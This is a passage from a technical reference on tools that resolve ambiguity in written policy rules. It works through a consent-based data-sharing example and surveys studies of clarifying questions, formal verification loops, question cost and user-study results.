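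Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal, so an agent with one fixed confidence threshold would tend to ask too much about animals or too little about patients. None of the tasks involved writing rules. Two 2026 papers also weigh acting against asking. *Act or Clarify?* uses expected regret, where regret is the loss from choosing an action that turns out not to be the best. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* averages the value of a possible answer over weighted interpretations.

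Dong and colleagues set in advance how bad each mistake would be, but a policy tool would have to ask the author, which adds another question. A rough ranking may be enough. In the second row of the table, the question about grouping comes first as long as a wrong grouping is more than 1.33 times as bad as a wrong meaning of consent, so the author doesn't have to decide whether the right figure is 5 or 50.

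The method also looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon when answers are unreliable. Suppose the tool assigns a 95% probability to the consent-suffices grouping, every mistake costs the same, and 10% of answers are wrong. If the author says no to Dana's colleague, the probability falls to 68%, and the tool would still choose consent-suffices. Since neither answer would change the choice, the question's calculated value is zero and the tool never asks it. Two no answers in a row would lower the probability to 19% and reverse the choice. Information gain gives the first question a value of about 0.12 bits because it measures the expected reduction in uncertainty, whether or not one answer can change the choice.

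## Turning the answers into a revised rule

Suppose the sharing rule's author has answered two questions. Dana's colleague may have her phone number because she agreed to that particular disclosure, but a box she once ticked in her settings isn't enough to let her brother have it. The author has now chosen the grouping in which consent suffices and the narrow meaning of consent, but the rule's wording hasn't changed and still fits both groupings and both meanings.

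### Four ways to record an answer

| Record | For the sharing rule | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen formalization | **consent OR (emergency AND relative)** | The verdict in all eight situations |
| A rewritten sentence | "The assistant may share a user's details with another person if (a) the user has consented, or (b) there is an emergency and that person is a relative. Otherwise, it must not." | The grouping, in words that staff can read |
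| A definition | "Consent means agreement to the particular disclosure. A general setting is not enough." | The meaning of one word |
| A judged case | "Dana has agreed that the assistant may give her phone number to a colleague, who is not a relative. There is no emergency. The assistant may give him the number." | The author's decision in one situation |

The formula is the most exact record, and a solver can compare any later version with it. But it doesn't show whether a ticked box counts as consent, because that depends on the variable's description. If the tool keeps only the formula, the English also stays ambiguous for the next employee or model that reads it.

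A definition can apply more widely than the author intended. The author was thinking about phone numbers, but if another rule lets the assistant send a newsletter to users who "have consented", a company-wide definition would stop the newsletter for everyone who agreed only through a general setting. Starting the definition with "In this rule" avoids the problem.

The judged case is the closest record of what the author decided, though a later reader can't tell from it why the colleague is allowed to have the number. The case's description is worth keeping along with its variable values. If the tool later splits "consent" into consent to a particular disclosure and general consent, the stored value "consent true" fits either variable, but the description still shows that Dana agreed to this disclosure.

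A case can go into the rule as an example or stay outside it as a test. Examples help human readers, but a model may ignore them. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to delete "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or only the extra copies. The request included an example of the first meaning, yet all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote deleted only the extra copies. The model followed the example after the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input" was added to the request. Newer models may pay more attention to examples, but rewording the rule is safer than relying on an example.

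Each case the author has judged can serve as a test for later versions of the rule. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a coding tool that has developers approve or reject proposed tests. The approved ones remain as regression tests, which run again after each change to catch anything that has stopped working. Cases that the author rejected are just as useful, because a rule that permitted all sharing would pass every test where the author said yes. In one of Lahiri's examples, experts rated a specification for finding the elements that two lists share as "strong". It required everything in the result to be in both lists, but an empty result always satisfied it. Only a test with a wrong result exposes this fault.

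### Why the new sentence needs checking

The revised rule given with the five steps at the start of this reference began, "The assistant may share a user's details with another person only if…". That wording settles the grouping, but read literally, "only if" forbids sharing when neither condition holds and leaves open whether sharing is allowed when one does. This is the weak sense of "unless" again. Dana's colleague is again a distinguishing case, because the literal reading no longer clearly permits sharing with him. The version in the table avoids this problem by using "if" and adding "Otherwise, it must not."

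A clear sentence can also conflict with other rules. In an example from Kiro, one rule requires an online shop to fulfil any submitted order that is in stock, and another forbids it to fulfil an order that has been cancelled and refunded. The two conflict when a customer resubmits a cancelled order, which neither rule mentions. The solver returns the smallest set of rules responsible, so the author only has to compare those two rules, not the whole document. By Kiro's own account, its rewriting stage can't rule out ambiguity or guarantee consistency. After editing the rules, the author can rerun the analysis on the affected ones and their interactions.

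Translating between formulas and sentences often changes the meaning. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had two models translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, put each formula back into English, and translate that English into logic again. A solver compared the two formulas. Without repair, they were equivalent for only 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. The rules that repair failed to fix included some with nested ANDs and ORs and some with exceptions. In the rules with exceptions, the English version tended to restate the exception as a positive rule, and the next translation reversed its meaning. The sharing rule has both nested conditions and an exception.

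Matching formulas don't prove that the first translation was right. If that translation drops a condition, the English and the second formula will lack it too. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives a similar warning about round trips. The problem is smaller once an author has chosen a formula by judging cases, because the tool then compares the new sentence with a formula the author has at least partly confirmed.

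The model may also change text it had no reason to touch. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of edits in which the second should exactly undo the first, such as splitting a ledger into several files and merging them again. The three best models had lost 3% to 6% of the content after two edits and 19% to 29% after 20. Those tasks reorganized whole documents, so changing one sentence should do less damage. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that a model's revisions changed the meaning of essays more than human revisions did, even when the model was told to make minimal edits. A tool should therefore replace only the sentence in question and compare the rest of the document with the old version.

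### A loop for revising the rule

A tool could combine these checks as follows:

1. Save the chosen formula and every case the author has judged, including the rejected ones.
2. Have a model rewrite the sentence or add a definition.
3. Translate the new text several times, in separate requests that don't contain the chosen formula.
4. Have a solver compare the translations with each other and with the chosen formula, run the saved cases as tests, and look for conflicts with other rules.
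5. If a check fails, revise the wording and go back to step 3. If the failure reveals a choice the author hasn't made, ask about it.
6. Show the author the new wording and the situations in which it changes the outcome, and put it into service only if the author approves.

The saved cases become useful when the company changes the rule on purpose. Until then, a sentence equivalent to the chosen formula will give the same verdicts. If the company later adds a condition for medical records, the new rule no longer has to match the old formula, but it should still let Dana's colleague get her phone number.

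Parts of this loop already exist. Jia and colleagues built SpecFix, which writes 20 programs from a software requirement, rewrites the requirement, and writes 20 more. It keeps the new wording only if the programs disagree less and pass more of the examples in the text. On the requirements it changed, the share of correct programs rose by about a third. The rewrites also improved other models' results by 9.6% on average, so they probably removed some ambiguity in the requirements themselves. But SpecFix doesn't consult anyone. When several groups of programs pass all the examples, it picks the largest group, which for policy rules can easily reflect the wrong reading.

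*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links each test to the requirement it checks. In its example, a program must find the most frequent element in a list, with a rule for breaking ties. For the list [1, 2], a draft specification wrongly accepted 2. Because the failing test was linked to the tie-breaking requirement, the model had to repair only that clause. The system then ran all the tests again. For the sharing rule, this method would link the colleague's case to the grouping and the brother's case to the definition of consent. If only the brother's case failed after an edit, the definition would be the part to check.

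A check in step 4 can fail even when the sentence is good, because the model may have mistranslated it. Amrollahi and colleagues used a model to find the faulty translation step and repaired only that step. This raised the share of equivalent formulas to between 78.9% and 94.7%, but the diagnosis was sometimes unreliable. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83% of attempts on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, mostly because the prompt instructed it to examine that step first. A tool that repeats the translation a few times before changing the text is less likely to make a good sentence worse.

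A revision can pass every saved case and still change other outcomes, as with AWS's workflow for making a policy pass its tests. Step 6 therefore includes changed outcomes as well as wording. For example, if the assistant had been following the relatives-only reading, the author would see that it may now share details with non-relatives who have the user's consent.

### An experiment on answers that get lost

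*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking questions leads to better formal specifications. It used 189 programming tasks from the Verina benchmark, 108 basic and 81 advanced. Each task calls for a specification in Lean, a language for statements and proofs that a computer can check. The specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines a correct result.

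In the ordinary condition, a model wrote the specification directly from the task description. In the other condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first asked a simulated developer questions, with a limit of three or ten, and wrote a fuller description in English. A model then translated that description into Lean. The simulated developer was also Sonnet 4.6, which could see the reference specification and was told to answer only the question, in plain language.

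A specification passed if Lean could process it and it met the benchmark's checks, such as accepting correct results and rejecting wrong ones. The table shows the share that passed. The brackets give the change in percentage points from asking no questions, followed by the 95% interval for that change:

| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
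| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% (−2.6; −10.1 to +4.8) | 56.1% (−4.2; −12.2 to +3.7) |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% (+6.3; 0.0 to +12.7) | 65.6% (+6.3; 0.0 to +12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% (+4.8; −0.5 to +10.1) | 64.6% (+4.8; −1.1 to +10.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% (+0.5; −5.8 to +6.9) | 60.3% (−3.2; −10.6 to +4.2) |

The largest gain was 12 tasks, with GPT-5.6, but even that interval starts at about zero, and all the others include both gains and losses. The intervals cover only the variation between tasks, so a second run of the same models could give different results. Raising the limit from three questions to ten didn't improve the total for any model, although the average number of questions asked rose from about 2.6 to 7.

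Many tasks changed in each direction, which the totals don't show. With GPT-5.6 and up to three questions, 24 tasks went from failing to passing and 12 went from passing to failing. When Sonnet 4.6 did every job, 24 improved and 29 got worse. Its losses were concentrated in postconditions. With up to three questions, 13 fewer tasks passed the checks for rejecting wrong results, and with up to ten, 19 fewer did.

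Many of these failures may have been problems with writing Lean rather than misunderstandings. Sonnet 4.6 produced 162 valid Lean specifications without questions and 147 after up to three questions. Among the valid ones, the share that passed rose from 70% to 74%, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two groups contain different tasks. A longer, more detailed description could well be harder to turn into valid Lean.

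One of the gains came on a task to compute the average of two whole numbers. The specification written without questions allowed a small margin, so it accepted 1 as the average of 1 and 0. When Sonnet 4.6 asked whether to use a margin or exact division, the developer chose exact whole-number division, which gives 0, and the new specification required it.

Another gain is less impressive. For a task about finding the longest shared beginning of two texts, the specification written without questions failed only because the benchmark's checker couldn't decide some of the tests. Sonnet 4.6 asked how many conditions the postcondition should have and what they were. The simulated developer could list all five because it had the reference specification, but few human authors could do the same.

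In the same task, Sonnet 4.6's summary included two claims that do not appear in the developer's three answers. It stated that the developer had chosen one formulation because it made proofs easier, and had not previously considered another point. These additions did no harm here, but in a company policy an invented reason could mislead whoever interprets the rule later.

An answer can therefore get lost or distorted in the summary or in the formalization. Allaham and colleagues didn't score the English descriptions separately, so their experiment can't show how often each happens. It also can't rank the models as translators, because each combination of models had its own dialogues. Nor did they test human authors, who may give vaguer or less consistent answers than a developer with the reference solution. Ye and colleagues report a much higher score of 86.6% on the same benchmark with Claude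 Opus 4.5, but their system could revise a specification repeatedly after failed tests, while Allaham and colleagues allowed one attempt.

A tool that has the author choose between existing formulas avoids part of this risk, because it can keep the chosen formula instead of writing a new one from a summary of the conversation. The English still has to match the formula, and the loop checks whether it does.

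### When the answers don't fit together

Sometimes no candidate agrees with everything the author has said, so PICK ends with an empty list. The easiest response is to show the author the conflicting cases side by side and ask whether both answers are correct, since one may be a mistake.

If they do, the tool can check whether the cases have the same variable values. Suppose the author lets the assistant give Dana's colleague her phone number with her consent, but not her medical records. In both cases, consent is true and the other two variables are false. No formula with only these variables can permit one and forbid the other, so generating more candidates won't help. The rule needs a variable for the kind of information, or the author can split it in two:

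- The assistant may share a user's contact details with another person if the user has consented, or if there is an emergency and that person is a relative.
- The assistant may share a user's medical records with another person only in the following cases: …

The author has to fill in the second rule, because one answer about a colleague doesn't settle whether a relative may see the records with Dana's consent, or whether a doctor may see them in an emergency.

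If two situations differ in their variable values, some formula will fit the author's answers to both. The author might let the colleague have the number with Dana's consent on an ordinary day but not in an emergency, perhaps because people under pressure agree to things too easily. The consent-suffices reading permits both and the relatives-only reading forbids both, so neither fits. The tool then has to add candidates to its list and, as PICK does, check them against the earlier answers. A candidate's fit is weak evidence that it's the right rule, because eight situations allow 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no rules and two answers still leave 64. The tool should ask the author for the reason behind the answers and test the new candidates with further cases.

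An exception is better when the general rule is right except in one kind of case. For example, if Dana has told the assistant not to share anything with her brother, the author may want that to hold even in an emergency. Adding "unless the user has told the assistant not to share details with that person" after condition (b) would do this, but it brings back the original problem, because the clause could apply to (b) alone or to both conditions. The readings differ if Dana refused last year but has now agreed to give her brother her new number. If the exception applies only to (b), her consent is enough, but if it applies to both conditions, the old refusal still blocks sharing. The author has to decide this too, and the revised sentence has to go through the loop again.

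If the author has changed their mind, the tool should stop using the old answer as a test but keep it with its date, so a later reader can see the change was deliberate. If the author can't decide, the rule can name someone to decide, such as the company's privacy officer. This leaves the case open without letting a model settle it without anyone noticing.

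## What the questions cost the author

The author of the sharing rule could probably answer its two questions in about a minute. For a whole handbook the time adds up, and the revision loop can add questions of its own. The cost has several parts, and a tool can reduce one while increasing another:

| Cost | For the sharing rule | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | One about the grouping, one about consent | Asking about readings nobody would hold |
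| Time and thought | Picturing Dana's case and deciding | A case the author has never considered |
| Expertise | Knowing the company's approach to privacy | A question that also needs a lawyer or an engineer |
| Wrong answers | A rule that wrongly blocks or permits sharing | Haste, or a misread detail |
| Interruption | Stopping other work to answer | Questions that arrive one at a time |

### Seconds or minutes

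Kiro's vendor, AWS, reportedly says that each question takes 10 to 15 seconds to answer. Neither Kiro's technical description of the feature nor its documentation gives a measurement to support this figure.

The question about Dana's ticked box has 36 words, which take 9 of the 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That leaves 6 seconds to decide what counts as consent. A developer who already knows that the company keeps records for audits could answer the "remove the record" question that fast, but someone who has to look up the audit policy could easily need two minutes.

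The difference matters for a large set of rules. Suppose a company has 200 rules and a tool asks three questions about each:

| | 15 seconds each | 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about all 200 rules (600 questions) | 2.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Questions about 40 of the rules (120 questions) | 30 minutes | 4 hours |

The second row assumes that the tool asks about only one rule in five, roughly the share of hemodialysis requirements that VERIMED flagged. Neither row accounts for wrong answers. If 5% of 600 answers are wrong, 30 wrong decisions go into the rules. Having a second person answer every question would double the time.

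The expertise needed to answer a question can be a greater burden than the time spent on it. Kiro hides the logic, so its users don't need to know formal methods, but they still need to know the subject. In the hemodialysis example, someone has to decide which air-volume limit applies at exactly 200 mL/min. If the requirement's author has to ask a clinician, the answer takes two people's time and may not come until the next day.

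The questions also take time to arrive. According to Kiro's documentation, the analysis takes minutes, and questions appear in the chat as they become ready. The author can either wait for them or start something else and keep coming back.

A tool can interrupt the author less often by asking several questions together. *ClarEval* reports that GPT-5-Coder does this, and might ask about sort order and data type in the same message. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.49 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.40 because, although it was competitive at detecting the user's intent, it tended to spread its questions across turns. Grouped questions give the author more to read at once, but both of the sharing rule's questions would fit on one screen. Grouping doesn't work when each answer determines the next question, as in a search for a network rule's position.

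### Questions that make no difference

Some questions waste time because no answer would change the result. Jia and colleagues argue that this often happens when a model writes its own clarifying questions. In their example, a program must "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", which is intended to mean swapping the case of every letter and then replacing the vowels. But in 90% of its attempts, DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of only the consonants.

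Jia and colleagues then used an automated version of ClarifyGPT, a system that asks questions when a model's programs behave differently from one another. Four of its five questions had nothing to do with the two readings. The fifth did, but the model standing in for the user gave an inconclusive answer. After the questions and answers were added to the requirement, the share of correct programs fell from 10% to zero.

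One example can't show how common such questions are, but the length of the clarified requirements also suggests a lot of padding. With GPT-4o, the questions and answers lengthened the requirements by an average of 262% in one set of programming tasks and 577% in another. Someone has to read the extra text, and in a company policy it could introduce new ambiguities.

Some questions have an expected information gain of zero, so a tool can catch them before asking. Tools that start from a difference between two formulas avoid them automatically, as long as the wording of each question preserves the difference.

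### Repairing the text without asking

SpecFix saves the author's time by asking nothing. It changed 24% of the requirements in Jia and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed every test, with the original requirements, with the automated ClarifyGPT's questions and answers added, and after SpecFix's repairs:

| Task set and model | Original | Model asks and answers | SpecFix |
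|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, DeepSeek-V3 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder | 84.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 82.0 | 82.3 | 87.6 |
| MBPP+, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.1 |
| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o | 78.2 | 77.6 | 80.6 |

SpecFix improved every row, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Jia and colleagues report an absolute overall gain of 4.3%, but that figure matches the average relative gain in their results. SpecFix's rewrites were also shorter than the versions with questions and answers. Jia and colleagues call the increase in length "modest", but GPT-4o's MBPP+ requirements more than tripled in length.

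Most of SpecFix's improvement came from examples already in the requirements. Jia and colleagues tested its two goals separately and together on HumanEval+ with GPT-4o. Aiming only for agreement between programs raised the score by 0.9%, aiming only for agreement with the examples raised it by 4.2%, and aiming for both raised it by 6.8%.

The examples matter because they are evidence of what the author wanted. One requirement was to calculate the surface area of a pyramid, but it didn't specify whether "height" meant the vertical height or the slant height. DeepSeek-V3's programs all behaved the same way, so their semantic entropy was zero, but they all failed the example. SpecFix used the example to infer that the author meant the slant height. Without it, the programs' agreement would have suggested that the requirement was clear.

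If a company handbook has no examples, a tool like SpecFix can rely only on the model's preference. If nine of ten translations of the sharing rule let Dana's colleague have her number, the tool can rewrite the rule until all ten do, but the company learns nothing new about what the rule's author wanted. Jia and colleagues accept that some ambiguities may need human input, and plan to study how to involve people efficiently.

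### Deciding when to ask

The simplest way to decide whether to ask a question is to have the model classify the text as ambiguous or not, but this can flag far too much. In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o classified 83% of the requirements in MBPP+ as ambiguous and rewrote them all. Sampling 20 programs and comparing their behaviour flagged 30%. This second method flagged fewer requirements than the first in five of the six combinations of model and task set, and about the same number in the other.

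An earlier method estimates how much people would disagree about the answer to a question. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, had a model write one clarifying question and then answer it ten times as if it were the user. The method groups equivalent answers and computes their entropy. In the published example, "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the clarifying question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. 80% of the simulated answers were awards won, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. A request whose answers split evenly would get priority.

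Simulating the user's replies is meant to separate an unclear request from a lack of knowledge. Measuring disagreement between the model's final answers doesn't separate the two, because a model may also give different answers when it doesn't know the facts, and the user can't help with that.

Zhang and Choi treated questions as a limited budget. They let the system ask about 10%, 20% or 30% of the inputs and measured how much of the improvement from asking about everything it achieved:

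| Model and task | Asking about 10% | Asking about 20% | Asking about 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, factual questions | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| Llama 2 13B, comparing two sentences | 14% | 23% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B, comparing two sentences | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| Picking inputs at random (expected) | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The best results are useful, since asking GPT-3's questions about 30% of the inputs brought almost half the possible gain. But the method was unreliable, beating the expected result of random choice in 12 of 18 cases across all the models, tasks and budgets. In the Llama 2 7B row, the extra questions in the largest budget reduced the total gain. The models are now old, and a model rather than a person generated the answers as well as the questions, using the known interpretations.

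Kiro's two entropy thresholds are similar, but they apply to each rule separately and don't limit the total number of questions. A company with 200 rules might prefer a limit on the total. If its privacy officer has one hour and each question takes two minutes, the tool would rank the questions and ask the top 30, preferably giving priority to the rules where a mistake would do the most harm.

Better questions may also reduce the number needed. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* compared an assistant before and after it was trained to clarify requests, using human participants. The trained version asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and people's answers contained less hedging and speculation. It also used about 1,420 fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per round, which saves computing time but not necessarily the participants' time.

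Sharma, in *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, describes a Kiro mode that asks only two to four questions at the start. Kiro first scans the project so that it doesn't have to ask things like which programming language the code uses. Then it writes the requirements, the design and the task list without stopping for approval. This suits a developer who knows exactly what to build, but it may only postpone some of the work. Kiro's documentation recommends running the full requirements analysis when nobody has reviewed automatically generated requirements, and that analysis asks more questions.

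### Filtering for surprising cases

Kiro's filter for surprising scenarios also saves time, but it depends on the model flagging the same scenarios that would surprise the author. In the earlier example, Dana told the assistant never to give her brother any information, yet both readings of her rule still let him have it in an emergency. The model might not flag this as surprising, because contacting relatives in an emergency is common practice, and Dana would then never see the case.

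A company could test the filter by adding a few randomly chosen discarded cases to each batch. If the author objects to one in 20 of them, the filter is hiding real problems. This takes a little extra time, but it lets the company estimate what the author is missing, which it can't do from the filter alone.

### Listing every reading at once

A tool can show every reading with its result instead of asking a question and waiting. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to do this for up to five readings in a single response. In one of their examples, the request is "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", and the response gives one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. This is the same kind of grouping problem as in the sharing rule, and the user can resolve it by picking a query.

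The model found every reading for 74% of ambiguous questions in one set of database requests, and for 49% in another set that it hadn't trained on. It found every answer to 61% of questions about short passages. It also listed false alternatives. When a question about a passage had only one correct answer, 41% of the model's answers matched it. For clear database requests, the figure was 75%.

Saparina and Lapata would rather a model offer extra interpretations than silently choose one, especially where safety is at stake. That is reasonable for a single request, but an author with 200 rules has to read and reject every false alternative. Three annotators checked whether 172 of the model's interpretations matched the answers paired with them, and on average they approved more than 90%. This shows that the explanations are usable, but the check didn't measure how long people need to choose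 between them.

Lists of readings also soon become too long to be practical. Allen's sales statute has eight readings, which is over the limit of five, and Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may work better beyond that limit.

### Answering questions or writing instructions

Even a few hundred questions may be less work than writing a precise policy unaided. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li (2023) had a model question users about their preferences on content recommendations, moral reasoning and which email addresses a program should accept. Users reported that answering took less effort than writing a prompt or labelling examples. The questions also raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

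Li's study is closer to a policy author's situation than studies in which people interpret someone else's request, because its users were describing their own wishes. The email task is also a small rule-writing exercise. But Li's method could use either open questions or unusual cases invented by the model, so the overall result doesn't show which takes less effort. Users' reports of effort also don't show how long the task took.

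Newer studies suggest the same, but they are small or indirect. In *QuAD* (2026), participants wrote instructions for finding differences between people's written responses, once by hand and once with help from AI agents. On a standard questionnaire, they reported a lower mental workload with the agents. The interface was the same both times, which makes the comparison fairer, but the agents did more than ask questions.

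*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) measured brain activity while people built prompts, either in ordinary conversation with a model or by answering a system's questions. Three of the four participants showed signs of lower mental load when answering the questions, but four people are too few for a general conclusion. The final conversation with the model was much shorter than a whole session without the system, but this comparison leaves out the time spent answering questions and waiting for the system to process the answers.

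The prompts from the question-based system averaged 2,251 words, compared with 538 words of user-written text in the ordinary sessions. At 240 words a minute, that is more than nine minutes of reading instead of about two. A user may send a long prompt to a model without reading it, but a policy's author has to approve every sentence.

*Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compares plain prompts, prompts improved with a checklist, and prompts that lead to clarifying questions. It measures effort by the number of turns before the user accepts an answer and by the number of tokens. Counting turns can hide differences in effort, because a turn counts the same whether a rule's author clicks "yes" or spends ten minutes checking the audit policy. The checklist is a useful comparison for policy tools, because a list such as "Does every 'unless' say what happens otherwise?" takes no work to generate and applies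 to every rule.

### When answering becomes too easy

Questions can also save time by making people check less. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants reviewed a model's responses, some of which contained errors. Those who had first answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds on a response before evaluating it, while the others spent 80.7 seconds. They spent less time on both wrong and correct responses. Participants consulted sources about equally in both conditions.

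A shorter review doesn't prove that people missed more errors, since the questions may have helped them understand the task. But the 26 seconds saved are more than the 15 seconds that AWS reportedly allows for a question. A tool that measured only total time could therefore seem to make up for the time spent on its questions, even if part of the saving came from less careful checking. When an author revises a policy, the final review is their chance to notice that the new wording has changed something else.

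The layout of a question can also influence the answer. People often stay with a default, and Kiro's first option, "keep as-is", looks like less work than accepting new text. A neutral question about "remove the record" would list "the record is gone" and "the platform keeps the record but hides it from users", without calling either the existing rule.

A company could measure how the layout affects its own authors' answers by showing the options in random order and including the "keep as-is" label only half the time. If many more people choose to destroy the record when that option comes first or has the label, some of the answers reflect the layout rather than a decision about records. Measuring the two effects separately matters because shuffling the options would fix only the effect of order.

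Authors may also agree with whatever the tool suggests. A proposed fix can look authoritative, particularly beside a technical explanation of the problem. The tool puts less pressure on the author if it asks what should happen in a concrete case and doesn't recommend an answer. It can also repeat some questions in different words to see whether the answers match. Repeating one question in 20 would add 30 questions to a set of 600, which would take 7.5 minutes or an hour at the two speeds in the budget.

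The easiest option for the author is to let a model answer the questions, which Kiro permits. Jia and colleagues' results suggest this adds little. When a model answered its own clarifying questions about programming tasks, the share of correct programs changed by −0.6 to +1.2 percentage points, even though the model could consult the examples in the requirements.

Delegating questions to a model is most reasonable when little is at stake, such as whether a confirmation message should appear before or after a page reloads. But the tool may later treat the model's answer as the author's. If a model answers that Dana's colleague may have her number and the tool saves this as a judged case, every later version of the rule must pass a test that the author never approved. The tool should record who gave each answer and keep a model's answers out of the tests until the author confirms them.

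## Whether the author's meaning becomes clearer

Questions to an author can make a rule clearer in three ways:

- **A match.** The tool ends up with the formula the author wanted. If the author meant that consent is enough, it keeps the consent-suffices formula.
- **A settled doubt.** The author notices a point they hadn't decided, such as whether a ticked box counts as consent, and decides it.
- **Uniform application.** Other people who read the revised rule reach the same verdicts. Two employees who used to disagree about Dana's colleague now both give him the number.

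Any of these can happen without the others. A tool can store the right formula without changing the English that employees read. Employees can also all apply a rule in the same wrong way. If a model rewrites the sharing rule so that only relatives qualify, everyone will refuse Dana's colleague, even if the author meant that consent is enough.

Most of the experiments measured matches. Prasad and colleagues measured them for PICK, and *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports them for TiCoder, the coding tool whose users approve or reject tests. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes SLEEC-LLM, which helps experts repair conflicting rules. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026)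 proposes DELTA, a measure of how uniformly people apply a rule. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), a language model checks how clearly Reddit's rules decide real cases.

| Study | Who took part | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| PICK | Programmers | Match with the researchers' descriptions |
| TiCoder | Programmers | Match with the researchers' tasks |
| APEL | University students | Match with other people's database requests |
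| Allaham and colleagues | A simulated developer | Match with a reference specification |
| Li | People with preferences of their own | Settled doubts, in so far as users reported new considerations |
| SLEEC-LLM | Experts in law, ethics and psychology | Whether conflicting rules became consistent |
| DELTA | US adults and simulated raters | Uniform application, without questions to an author |
| Reddit | A language model | Whether the rules also support the opposite decision |

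### PICK: judging cases or reading formulas

Prasad and colleagues recruited programmers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each problem had a plain description and several candidate formulas. A control group could pick a formula from the list, answer that none was right, or say they were unsure. Two other groups judged cases with PICK, one with the formulas on screen and one without. Each group had 50 people. One experiment used regular expressions and another used access-control policies.

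The table shows how many people in each group got the right result:

| Problem | Picked from the list | Judged cases, formulas shown | Judged cases, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
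| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The PICK groups did better than the control group in all 14 comparisons. Over the seven problems, the control group averaged 42%, compared with 64% for people who judged cases with the formulas shown and 69% for those who didn't see them. Showing the formulas made no statistically significant difference. Eight of the 14 differences from the control group were significant at the 5% level, but only four, all from the word and date problems, would remain so after a strict correction for making 14 comparisons. The consistent direction is still encouraging, although the comparisons aren't independent because the same people worked on several problems.

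The word problem shows how cases help. The description called for words made of *a* and *b*, at least two letters long, with a *b* in every even position. In the control group, 19 people chose a formula that accepts only words with an even number of letters, and 11 chose the correct one. The error is easy to miss until someone tries "aba", which fits the description but is rejected by the formula. Experienced people made such mistakes too. Thirteen members of the control group regularly used or wrote regular expressions, and none solved both this problem and the date problem.

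### When no candidate fits

For the date problem, the right response was to reject every candidate. In the control group, 13 people did so, 32 picked a wrong formula and five were unsure. The most popular wrong formula, with 19 votes, mixes up the lengths of the months, so it accepts April 31 and rejects January 31. With PICK, 35 people rejected every candidate when they could see the formulas, and 33 did when they couldn't.

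This may be the most useful result for policy authors, because a model's samples often don't include the intended reading. But people can also wrongly reject every candidate. Each access-control problem had a correct policy among its candidates, yet people in each PICK group were two to four times as likely as the control group to reject them all. Some of the success on the date problem may therefore come from a general tendency to reject too much.

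Prasad and colleagues point out that the control group's mistakes were harder to notice, because people who chose wrongly ended up with a policy similar to the right one. For a rule about medical records, having no policy seems better than having a subtly wrong one, because the author at least knows that something went wrong, as long as there is time to start again.

### Temporal rules and the number of cases

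A third experiment used linear temporal logic, the language for sequences of events that PICK supports. The problems were about colored lights on an instrument panel. The candidates came from two earlier studies in which people trained in this logic had written formulas, many of them wrong. This time, 50 programmers who didn't need to know the logic judged cases without seeing any formulas.

| Description | Candidates | Median number of cases judged by people who got it right | Accuracy compared with the trained people |
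|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 14 | Clearly higher |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then stays off | 7 | 16 | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | Lower, not significant |

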